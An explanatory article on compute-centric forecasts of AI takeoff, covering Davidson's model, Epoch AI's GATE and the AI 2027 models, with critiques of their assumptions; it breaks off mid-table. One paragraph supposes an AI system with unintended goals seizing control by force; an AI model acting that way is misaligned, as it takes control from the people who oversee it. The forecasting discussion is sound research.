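# Criticisms of compute-centric models of AI takeoff

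## What is a compute-centric model of AI takeoff?

A compute-centric model of AI takeoff estimates how long takeoff will last, mainly from the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, adjusted for improvements in their methods. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it, or far surpassing it. The best-known model is Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023. Its median estimate is about three years.

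In these models, money buys chips, more chips and better algorithms yield more capable AI, and more capable AI can take over more tasks, which adds to economic output. The added output then feeds back into spending on chips, so the models predict acceleration and not just a steady trend. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, show three such loops. AI that automates more tasks attracts more investment, speeds up the design of cheaper hardware, and speeds up research on algorithms. Each of these makes the next AI more capable.

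### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Capability takeoff is how fast AI systems improve, and impact takeoff is how fast their effect on the economy and the physical world grows.

Davidson measures capability takeoff as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does. Even a plumber's work includes some, such as looking at the leak, choosing a plan and deciding what to do with the wrench next. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable, and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the job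 needs. The measure covers what AI could do, even if nobody has deployed it.

Davidson measures impact takeoff by GDP, the total value of what an economy produces. The main measure in *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of the work, is the time world GDP growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. The recent rate is about 3%. Davidson also discusses a definition from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

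AI's capabilities can improve sharply without a similar increase in its impact. *AI #196*, by the blogger Zvi, recounts that in November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. That is a large step in what AI can do, but proving a theorem about primes adds almost nothing to GDP that month. AI's impact can also grow without any model improving, when firms adopt technology that already exists, such as when a hospital starts using a two-year-old model.

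Davidson gives a more extreme example of capability takeoff and impact takeoff happening at different speeds. Suppose regulations keep AI almost entirely out of the economy while its abilities improve for years, until a system with goals its makers did not intend seizes control by force. Capability takeoff would have been gradual, while impact takeoff would have taken perhaps a few days. Davidson thinks impact is probably more important than capability but harder to forecast, because more things influence it, and considers the framework most reliable on capability.

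A good deal of disagreement about takeoff comes from confusing when an AI capability will exist with when the economy will change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, points out that computer scientists usually forecast the former and economists the latter. A prediction of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks) by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

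Writers also apply the word "fast" to different periods of AI progress. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence and called it fast if it took minutes to days. Davidson's three years cover an earlier period, from useful but limited AI to human-level AI. Davidson's best guess is that going from there to superintelligence takes less than one additional year. So a takeoff without sudden jumps can still take only a few years.

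### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on two decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Algorithmic progress is an improvement in methods that gives a model the same ability with less compute, or more ability with the same compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

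Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later, it trains another with four times as much compute, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using new methods that need 2.5 times less compute for the same result. With the first year's methods, matching the new model would take 4 × 2.5 = 10 times as much compute as the first run. The new run therefore used 10²⁶ effective FLOP, an increase of one order of magnitude.

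These growth rates are close to the historical ones. According to Davidson's slides, over the decade before the report, the compute used in the largest training runs grew by about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of roughly 4), and better algorithms added about 0.4 (a factor of roughly 2.5). Together, these increased effective compute about tenfold a year. Of the 0.6 orders of magnitude from compute, about 0.5 came from higher spending and only 0.1 from cheaper chips.

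Estimates of algorithmic progress are rougher because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers instead compare how much compute older and newer methods need to reach the same score. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) lists three such estimates. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given result halved every 16 months according to one study and every 9 months according to another. In language models, it halved about every 8 months.

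Effective FLOP are defined relative to a base year. Davidson counts in FLOP at 2020 efficiency, whereas *GATE* sets efficiency to 1 at the start of 2025, so a figure from one must be converted before it is used in the other.

The definition also implicitly assumes that better algorithms can substitute for more hardware. If effective compute is all that matters, a laboratory that finds algorithms ten times as efficient gains exactly as much as one that buys ten times as many chips. Without that equivalence, it would be much harder to argue that AI could improve itself rapidly on a fixed stock of hardware.

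### Why forecasters chose compute

The alternatives were not very good. One can ask experts, but Sarma and colleagues report that a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second is a stricter condition, since it requires that someone deploy the machines. Still, 69 years is a lot to get from a change of wording, and it is hard to plan around forecasts that are so sensitive to how the question is phrased.

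Compute can be counted and priced, so forecasters can use guesses about budgets to guess how large training runs will be. *GATE* gives a price of about $30,000 and a speed of around 10¹⁵ operations a second for an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI training. That is about 10¹⁸ operations a year for each dollar, so a billion dollars' worth of chips would perform about 10²⁷ operations a year, not counting the cost of power, cooling and networking.

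Training compute for frontier models has also grown steadily, increasing four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. A trend that has lasted that long is at least a reasonable place to start an extrapolation, even if it has to end at some point.

Most importantly, AI systems have become more capable as the compute used to train them has grown. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the first well-known scaling laws for language models. These are simple formulas that predict a model's error from a few broad properties, such as its size and the amount of text it trains on. Each doubling of the inputs cuts the error by a consistent fraction, and the pattern has held over several orders of magnitude. But scaling laws forecast how well a model predicts the next piece of text, not which jobs it can do. Every compute-centric takeoff model needs a further estimate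 to connect the two, and the evidence for that estimate is much weaker.

Forecasts of AI progress based on computing power have a mixed but respectable record. *GATE* recounts that in 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the part of the brain that handles sight had about 1.6 million times the computing power of contemporary machine vision systems. At the pace of Moore's law, the gap would close in about 40 years, and computer vision did become impressive around 2016. Moravec did worse on AI in general. In 1988 he forecast human-level AI for 2010, and by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which builds such models itself, nonetheless rates the method's record as surprisingly good compared with what Moravec's contemporaries would probably have predicted.

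### When one input runs short

Elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. For example, if ovens become 1% more expensive relative to bakers, the elasticity is the percentage by which a bakery raises its ratio of bakers to ovens.

At an elasticity of zero, bakers and ovens are needed in a fixed ratio, so bakers beyond that ratio add nothing. Above 1, enough extra bakers can make up for any shortage of ovens. Between zero and 1, extra bakers help because they can load the ovens more tightly and keep them running through the night, but the ovens still limit total output, however many bakers there are.

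Say the elasticity is two-thirds, bakers and ovens each account for half of the bakery's costs, and the number of ovens stays the same. Doubling the number of bakers then produces about 37% more bread. Ten times as many bakers produce 2.3 times the original amount, and an unlimited number would produce four times the original amount.

Davidson's best guess for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well plentiful AI labour can make up for the tasks that AI cannot yet do, is also two-thirds. (Modellers usually express this as ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity, so two-thirds becomes −0.5.) *GATE* cites measurements for whole economies of between 0.45 and 0.87. Davidson describes the available evidence as only weakly relevant, which seems fair, since no economy has yet had billions of digital workers.

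People who argue about bottlenecks in takeoff mostly disagree about which input limits output and how easily other inputs can substitute for it. The limiting input might be chips for running experiments, tasks that still need a person, or physical equipment. Davidson gives the example of building a house, which requires materials and machines that no amount of thinking can replace. For that reason, going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might raise GDP by much less than a factor of two.

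### The family of models

Modern compute-centric models begin with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, which used the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a human-level AI, then estimated when developers would have that much. Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model kept this starting point and added the effect of AI on investment and research. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lets anyone change that model's inputs and rerun it. In 2025 Epoch AI released *GATE*, which places similar feedback loops inside a model of the whole economy, where society divides its output each year between consumption, chips, research and other capital.

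The models behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, start from the task horizon rather than the human brain. The task horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. The models use it to estimate when AI will be able to do all of a leading company's coding. The AI Futures Project replaced them with a new model in December 2025 and revised it in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the project moved its forecasts earlier again in November 2026, after the evaluation organisation METR reported on the pace of progress inside Anthropic.

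Davidson and Houlden studied a narrower question at Forethought, another research group. They modelled whether AI that improves its own algorithms could keep accelerating without additional hardware, a scenario called a software-only intelligence explosion.

"Compute-centric" describes some of these models better than others. In most simulations of the AI Futures Project's model, most of the progress towards AGI comes from software, so the argument that chip supply will slow down is a stronger objection to Bio Anchors than to later models. The AI Futures Project also notes that both compute and algorithms have grown faster than Davidson expected.

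### Where the objections apply

One general criticism is that many of the inputs to these models are guesses, so the output may mostly reflect the views of whoever made them. Each of the other main objections is to a particular step in the chain from compute to impact.

- From money to compute: chip factories, power supply and data centres take years to build and a great deal of money, so training compute may not keep growing at the rate the forecasts need.
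- From compute to capability: a single number may leave out things that matter in their own right, such as data. Davidson's model has no separate place for data or for the simulated environments in which AI systems practise.
- From capability back to better algorithms: researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a huge number of AI researchers sharing the same chips may not get results much sooner.
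- From capability to use: Davidson's model includes no delay between developing an AI and deploying it, whereas real firms have to reorganise their work and real regulators have to approve things.
- From use to growth and invention: a few necessary tasks that stay slow or costly could limit the output of the whole process, even if AI does everything else almost for free.

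## How does the best-known model get from compute to a three-year takeoff?

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) calculates how many years takeoff lasts by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance, which Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap, is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do only 20% of them. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run.

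The speed depends on three quantities, which multiply together:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

"Software" means the efficiency of the algorithms, and FLOP per dollar is how much computing a dollar buys. Because the quantities multiply, their combined growth in orders of magnitude is the sum of the growth in each.

Davidson did the sum first with a very simple model and then by simulation, with the Full Takeoff Model. At each time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and converts it into a share of tasks that AI can do. It then works out how much that AI adds to research and to the economy before the next step. The estimate changed a lot along the way:

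| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
| --- | --- |
| Simple model, counting only human investment | 8 years |
| Full Takeoff Model, counting only human investment | 12 years |
| Full Takeoff Model, adding the effects of AI automation | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 years |

### How far is it from 20% to 100%?

Davidson's best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000. In the central scenario, AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks takes 10³² FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, and AI that can do all of them takes 10³⁶. (The model fills in the levels between by assumption.)

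The evidence for this guess is thin and mixed. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, used about 300 times as much training compute as its predecessor GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons between human brains imply a much smaller gap. A 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points, so a very speculative extrapolation is that a brain ten times as large would add about 120. That might be enough to cross the gap with only one or two orders of magnitude more training compute. But this comparison doesn't account for the possibility that an AI is excellent at some tasks and very bad at others, which could let quite limited systems automate a lot of work early.

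Another argument is based on task length. If AI could learn 20% of tasks by practising on ten-second problems but needed month-long problems to learn the rest, the gap would exceed five orders of magnitude. Davidson considers any gap from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

The gap also depends on the word "readily", which means that firms could profitably adapt within a year. If an AI could process a hospital's insurance claims only after three years of rebuilding the record system, that task doesn't count. It would count if the work took six months and paid for itself, even if the hospital's managers never did it.

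This definition makes the gap smaller. Automating part of a job often means reorganising the whole job, so an AI may have to be quite capable before it can readily take over even a fifth of the work. By then it may not be far from being able to do all of it.

The 20% starting point is a high bar. World GDP was about $100 trillion when Davidson wrote, and roughly half of it went to labour, so AI at that level could add about $10 trillion a year. Estimates of the AI market at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so Davidson concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

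### Eight years from human investment alone, or twelve

The simple model assumes that AI contributes nothing to its own development. Davidson describes it as roughly what would happen if developers used their AIs only for demonstrations. Investors would still be impressed and put in more money. In the forecast, spending accelerates once companies and governments "wake up" to AI's value, which the Full Takeoff Model sets at the point when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. After that, four things increase the effective compute in the largest training run:

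| Source of growth | Davidson's 2023 forecast | Orders of magnitude a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World spending on AI chips | Doubles about every 3 years | 0.1 |
| FLOP per dollar | Doubles about every 3 years at first, then faster | 0.1, rising |
| Software | Doubles about every 2.2 years | 0.14 |
| Largest run's share of the world's AI chips | Rises quickly to a cap | About 0.3, then zero |

The forecasts for chips and software come from a semi-endogenous growth model, a standard tool in economics in which research improves technology but each improvement takes more research than the last. Davidson fitted it to historical data and found that each doubling of total spending to date on chip research had produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software, each doubling of total research spending had produced only about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. If total spending on software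 research grows by 25% a year, software improves by about 31% a year (25 × 1.25), which gives the doubling time of 2.2 years.

Altogether, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first. Growth slows to about 0.4 once the largest run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. Davidson assumes that the rising share covers one of the four orders of magnitude. The other three, at 0.4 a year, take about eight years, so growth averages about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.

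A smaller gap would make the takeoff much shorter. If the gap were two orders of magnitude instead of four, the rising share would cover half of it, and the rest would take only two or three years. So the simple model can produce a fast takeoff without AI doing any research, but only if the gap is small.

The Full Takeoff Model treats human investment in more detail and gives 12 years for the same four orders of magnitude. It includes complications the simple model leaves out, such as the delay between designing a better chip and manufacturing it, and the fact that doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the pace of research.

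### AI's own contribution cuts twelve years to five

Davidson then lets AI do some of the tasks. Suppose it takes over half of them. People can concentrate on the other half, and if AI at least matches what they used to produce on the tasks they left, total output doubles. Developers can also run many more AIs than there were workers, so output on the automated tasks keeps growing. The gain from this depends on how much the remaining human tasks limit total output. With Davidson's elasticity of two-thirds (ρ = −0.5), unlimited AI labour would raise output by up to another factor of four.

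In general, if AI automates a fraction *x* of tasks, output rises by at least 1/(1 − *x*) and at most 1/(1 − *x*)³:

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum increase in output | Maximum increase in output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.25 times | About 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The same arithmetic applies to research on chips and algorithms. At first, automating half of the tasks in AI research would at least double the research done in a year. The effect then weakens because further improvements get harder to find. AI's contribution also multiplies the human one, so if people double their investment in chip research and AI doubles what that investment achieves, the total effort quadruples.

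AI labour does not become scarce in Davidson's model, because training an AI takes far more compute than running one copy of it. His central values imply that by the time anyone trains AGI, there would be enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies. By comparison, only tens of thousands of people were working on the algorithms of leading AI systems.

The model limits what these workers can achieve, because some tasks require machines. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up chip research about a hundredfold. In software research, the limit comes from the computing power needed for experiments.

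AI also raises GDP, which leaves more money for training runs, but early in takeoff this matters much less than faster research. If economic growth increased from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run would grow four percentage points faster. That adds less than 0.02 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.14 from software before AI helps.

With automation included, the central estimate falls from 12 years to five.

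### From five years to three

None of the inputs is known precisely, so Epoch AI, which programmed the model, ran a Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 runs with inputs drawn at random from Davidson's ranges. The simulation correlated inputs that seemed likely to move together, so, for example, fast growth in chip research spending usually came with fast growth in software research spending. Davidson also rejected combinations that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research.

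The median takeoff among the simulations that reached full automation by 2100 was 2.9 years. In a tenth of them it took 0.8 years or less, and in another tenth 12.5 years or more. The median is below the central estimate of five years for two reasons. First, a large gap can't occur together with a low requirement for AGI, and ruling out that combination reduced the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about four years. Second, the simulations allowed for AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of all tasks, it might already be doing 40% of those in AI research, which shortens the median takeoff by roughly another year.

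The final years of takeoff are where most of the acceleration happens. These are the median doubling times in the simulations:

| Years before full automation | Software | FLOP per dollar | World output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

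(Davidson thinks the figures for world output are too fast, because the model lets firms use new AI immediately.)

Most of the speed comes from AI helping to build better AI. Of the nine years between the 12-year estimate and the three-year one, adding automation removes seven, making AI research easier to automate removes about one more, and the smaller gap removes only one. The exact split depends on the order of the changes, but only a very different order would make this feedback unimportant. If AI turns out to contribute little to AI research, the model's central forecast goes back to roughly a decade, so the objections to this step deserve the most attention.

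When Davidson varied the inputs one at a time, the compute needed to train AGI and the size of the gap had the largest effects on takeoff. The efficiency lost when many researchers work in parallel and the returns to software research came next, and both help determine how strong the feedback is. Reducing the median compute requirement for AGI from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP shortened the median takeoff to 1.7 years.

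A slower takeoff can mean that AGI arrives sooner. If the requirement for AGI stays the same, a wider gap means that useful AI comes earlier and has longer to speed up research. Partly because of this speedup, the model's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years before the date in Bio Anchors, although both used the same estimates of the compute required.

### What Davidson left out

Davidson acknowledges the model's limitations, which don't all bias its forecast in the same direction. The model omits data and training environments. If these are slow to produce, takeoff will be slower than the model predicts, but it could be faster if developers can produce them quickly.

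The model leaves out delays in deploying AI, which Davidson expects to be short in AI research and chip production because neither needs public acceptance and both face fewer regulations than most industries. The model also assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over immediately become productive at something else. Its treatment of investment is crude as well, because spending suddenly starts growing faster at "wake-up" and nothing in the model explains why investors would choose this.

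The model's takeoff might be too slow in one respect, because it assumes that capabilities improve smoothly with more effective compute. A sudden advance could take AI across even a wide gap. Davidson estimates about a 6% chance of a jump, somewhere around the human range, worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

Davidson then adjusted the results using his own judgment. He added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year, to account for a possible jump. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general, to account for delays in deployment, in moving researchers to new work and in gathering data.

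| Percentile | Monte Carlo simulation | Davidson's overall view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20th | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 20 years |

The median hardly moved because the two adjustments roughly cancelled out at that point in the distribution. The omissions still matter, because someone who doubted the sudden jump but accepted the delays would end up with a noticeably longer median. Davidson described these probabilities as "still massively in flux", and they exclude any deliberate effort to slow AI down for safety.

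### GATE: the same idea inside a whole economy

*GATE* addresses some of these gaps, mainly the one around investment. Davidson guesses how spending will rise, whereas *GATE* calculates how to divide each year's output to give households the most satisfaction from consumption over the long run. Investors in the model therefore respond to the value of future automation, without a separate moment when they recognize that value.

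The model has three parts. The first turns investment into effective compute. The second converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" to do them. The third combines those workers with people and capital to produce output. Developers can use more compute to run an AI instead of training a larger one. By default, a hundred times more compute for running an AI can replace ten times more for training, up to a limit.

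Expanding the stock of chips quickly is expensive in *GATE*, because factories and specialised equipment take time to build. Suppose that new chips in a year amount to a fraction *x* of the existing stock. With the default settings, they cost more than the ordinary price by a factor of

((1 + 2*x*)⁴ − 1) / 8*x*

Adding 10% to the stock of chips in a year raises the price per chip by about a third. Adding 50% raises it to 3.75 times the ordinary price, and doubling the stock raises it to ten times. Chips wear out or become obsolete at a rate of 30% a year. Algorithms can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as they were at the start of 2025, and waste heat eventually limits how much computing the planet can support.

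In *GATE*, unlike in Davidson's model, progress in algorithms depends on how much money society spends on research, so AI speeds up research mainly by making the economy richer. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, acknowledge that a software-only intelligence explosion can't happen in *GATE* unless the whole economy grows at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year. A shortage of compute for experiments is therefore mostly a problem for Davidson's forecast. Slow adoption by firms is a bigger problem for *GATE*, because the extra output has to appear before anyone can reinvest it.

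According to Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE*, the world could still gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even if research brings only modest returns. Investment in computing could exceed 10% of world GDP, and annual economic growth would rise to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3%. Potlogea and Ho report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year, a common threshold for explosive growth, when the share is between 50% and 70%.

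Some of the model's results are implausibly large. By default it forecasts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also puts the optimal investment in AI in 2025 at $25 trillion, roughly 80 times its starting level of spending on chips and AI research. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may really be investing too little, but they also accept that investors may see something the model gets wrong. I think the second explanation is at least as likely, and it is a reason to distrust the model's dates in particular.

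A more realistic version of the model adds three obstacles that could slow growth. AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, and workers who lose a task to AI never move to another. With all three obstacles, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. The first two obstacles reduce initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above any observed level.

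This is decent evidence that those obstacles don't prevent rapid growth, but weaker evidence about the obstacles the model omits. *GATE* leaves out delays in adopting AI, the need to build robots for physical work, the supply of data, competition between AI companies, regulations that reserve some jobs for people, and any explicit limit on electricity. It also leaves out improvements in technology outside AI. That omission makes its growth estimates too low, because AI can't raise growth in the model by inventing better medicines or materials.

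Epoch AI treats the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts, and trusts the numbers much less than the general pattern. Its *Epoch impact report 2025* still lists calibrating the model against real-world data as work to do.

### Which of the 2023 numbers have changed?

Davidson's inputs were best guesses from early 2023, and some are now out of date. The defaults in *GATE*, from March 2025, show where estimates had moved:

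| Input | Davidson, 2023 | *GATE*, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recent doubling time for software efficiency | 2.5 years | About 1 year |
| Doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Substitution between tasks (ρ) | −0.5 | −0.65 |
| Compute needed to automate all tasks | 10³⁶ FLOP at 2020 efficiency | About 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP at 2025 efficiency |
| Effective FLOP gap | 4 orders of magnitude | About 6 orders of magnitude |

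The faster software trend favours a faster takeoff. Davidson knew that most measurements showed software efficiency doubling every one to two years, but chose a cautious doubling time of 2.5 years for AGI. Davidson estimated that a less cautious figure would bring AGI forward by two to five years and also shorten takeoff. The wider gap favours a slower takeoff, and so does the new value of ρ, which makes unautomated tasks a tighter bottleneck.

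The two models' compute requirements are almost the same number of FLOP, but the one stated at 2025 efficiency is effectively higher, because a FLOP achieves more at 2025 efficiency than at 2020 efficiency. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) points out that both models took their requirement from the method in Bio Anchors. The two figures therefore aren't independent estimates, and their similarity is little reassurance that either is right.

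The strength of the feedback was almost pure speculation in 2023, but by 2026 people could at least try to measure it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI assistance doubles coding speed. The evidence behind this estimate varies widely. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey inside Anthropic, the average answer was four times.

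Coding is only part of AI research, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that effective research labour has increased 1.7 times. By Davidson's formula, that would correspond to automating between 16% and 41% of research tasks. The estimate is uncertain and the conversion is rough, but the result suggests that AI research may already be near 20% automation, the point from which Davidson measures takeoff.

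Later modellers have also tried to make fewer guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. Most of its simulations show research output rising 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, even without the fully automated coding and superhuman research judgement behind the fastest forecasts.

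## How much do the results depend on assumptions built into the models?

Davidson's 10,000 simulations vary the model's inputs but all use the same equations. If one of the equations is wrong, every simulation is wrong in the same way, and readers can't tell this from the range of results. Some of the assumptions in those equations are also hard to spot without reading the code.

### Two numbers set the difficulty of every task

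Davidson's model uses estimates of how much effective compute it takes to automate 5% of cognitive tasks, 10%, 50% and so on. Nobody has separate evidence for each level, so the code calculates all the requirements from the requirement for full automation, *R*, and the effective FLOP gap between 20% and 100% automation. It divides *R* by a different power of *u* for each level, where *u* is the seventh root of the gap.

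Someone might accept Davidson's figure of 10³² FLOP for 20% automation but have good reason to think the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶. Perhaps those tasks require training partly by trial and error and the first 20% don't. AlphaStar, a system that learned to play the video game StarCraft II this way, was about the same size as the early language model GPT-1 but took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to train.

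The gap then grows from four orders of magnitude to seven, and *u* rises from about 3.7 to 10. The table gives each requirement as a power of ten, so 32 means 10³² FLOP. The last column comes from a critic who rewrote this part of the code.

| Share of tasks automated | Formula in the code | Davidson's best guess | Harder final tasks, original code | Harder final tasks, rewritten code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
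| 100% | *R* | 36 | 39 | 39 |
| 50% | *R*/*u*⁴ | 33.7 | 35 | 36.7 |
| 20% | *R*/*u*⁷ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | *R*/*u*^8.5 | 31.1 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| 5% | *R*/*u*^9.5 | 30.6 | 29.5 | 30.6 |

The compute needed to automate 5% of tasks falls about twelvefold, even though nothing in this scenario makes the simple tasks easier. In the model, investors "wake up" and sharply increase their spending at 6% automation, so the surge in investment arrives about 2.5 years sooner.

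The rewritten code sets the requirement for each level below 20% at a fixed fraction of the 20% requirement, and sets the 50% requirement at a weighted average of those for 20% and 100%. Making the final tasks harder then does not change when the investment surge happens, and takeoff lasts 11 years, compared with about 8.6 in the original code.

The formula also causes problems when the gap is small. If AI that can do 20% of tasks, at 10³² FLOP, needs only one clever trick to do the rest, the gap is roughly zero orders of magnitude, *u* is 1, and every level in the table becomes 10³². AI is then almost useless until it can do everything, so investment ramps up three years later than in Davidson's central scenario. That delay offsets much of the trick's benefit, and AGI arrives only a little over a year sooner, compared with 3.4 years sooner in the rewritten code.

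The rewritten version isn't obviously right either. Changing the gap doesn't affect the spacing of tasks below 20%, but Davidson thinks that if tasks above 20% are closer together, those below it probably are too. He doesn't fully agree with the original formula, though. He expects the distance from 1% to 20% automation to be at least about as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, but with his best guesses the code makes it at most half as large.

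With Davidson's best guesses, the two versions give the same requirement at every level, so his central estimate of five years doesn't change. The formula matters in simulations with an unusually wide or narrow gap, and for anyone who enters their own numbers to see what their views imply.

### Does a slower takeoff bring AGI forward?

Davidson concludes that, for a given AGI requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI. This result comes from widening the gap in the model while holding every other input fixed, but in the real world other inputs may change along with the gap.

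If takeoff is slow because the harder tasks are full of bottlenecks, the same bottlenecks might make it harder for plentiful AI labour to compensate for the tasks that people still do. They might also make AI expensive to fit into a business, so that firms only want models that are cheap to run and developers can't get more out of a smaller model by running it for longer. To represent this, the critic widened the gap from four to seven orders of magnitude, lowered ρ in research from −0.5 to −1.25 and removed the option of trading training compute against runtime compute. With the lower ρ, automating half of research tasks can raise output at most 3.5 times instead of 8. AGI then comes later than in Davidson's central scenario, even though takeoff is slower and AGI still needs 10³⁶ FLOP.

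So the conclusion that a slower takeoff means earlier AGI follows only if the causes of a slow takeoff are independent of the other causes of late AGI, and Davidson doesn't argue that they are. The proposed mechanism is still sensible, since in a slow takeoff useful AI arrives early and has longer to speed up research. But this brings AGI forward only if other things are equal, and changing one parameter in a model can't show whether they are.

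Davidson also concludes that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop. AI progress is already fast and will probably be faster once AI can do 20% of tasks. If ten years at that pace isn't enough to reach AGI, the remaining tasks must be much harder than the first 20%, which are already well beyond the AI of 2023. Davidson adds that if AGI is easy to develop, this limits the gap, because the gap can't be larger than the distance from today's largest training run to AGI.

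This is a decent argument, but "hard" has to mean "needs a lot of compute", because that is the only kind of difficulty in the model. The later tasks might instead be hard because high-quality data for them is scarce. Investors could then lose patience and cut spending, and takeoff could take 15 years even though the compute requirement was modest. This would require a fairly severe and lasting data shortage, so it is not the most likely outcome, but the model can't provide evidence against it because its equations don't include data.

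Automation may also create jobs that AI can't yet do. If it does, automating every task that existed in 2020 would still leave some work for people. Davidson suggests handling this by lowering ρ and counting the new tasks in the AGI requirement. The requirement then depends on which tasks exist when AGI arrives, and therefore on the arrival date, which the model is supposed to forecast.

These objections all concern the model's structure. Davidson lists factors the model leaves out and estimates whether each would make takeoff faster or slower. Such corrections make sense if the structure is roughly right and a few terms are missing, but the model's results can't establish that.

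### How the AI 2027 models worked

The results of the April 2025 models behind *AI 2027* also depended heavily on the choice of equation. The models forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of the two models extrapolated METR's measurements of the task horizon, which is the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. It started with a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and a median doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters then chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. One chose six weeks and another, Eli Lifland, chose ten years. Finally, the model moved the coder's arrival earlier to account for AI's help with the research.

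The forecasters gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. (The rest went to growth that slows down.) If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that about 3.6. An infinite series of such doublings adds up to a finite time:

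4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

After 45 months, the horizon is infinite. The choice of target therefore matters much less on this curve than on the exponential one. Moving the target from six weeks to ten years adds 8 months instead of 28. These figures leave out the help from AI and count a working year as 2,000 hours:

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time with exponential growth | Time with superexponential growth |
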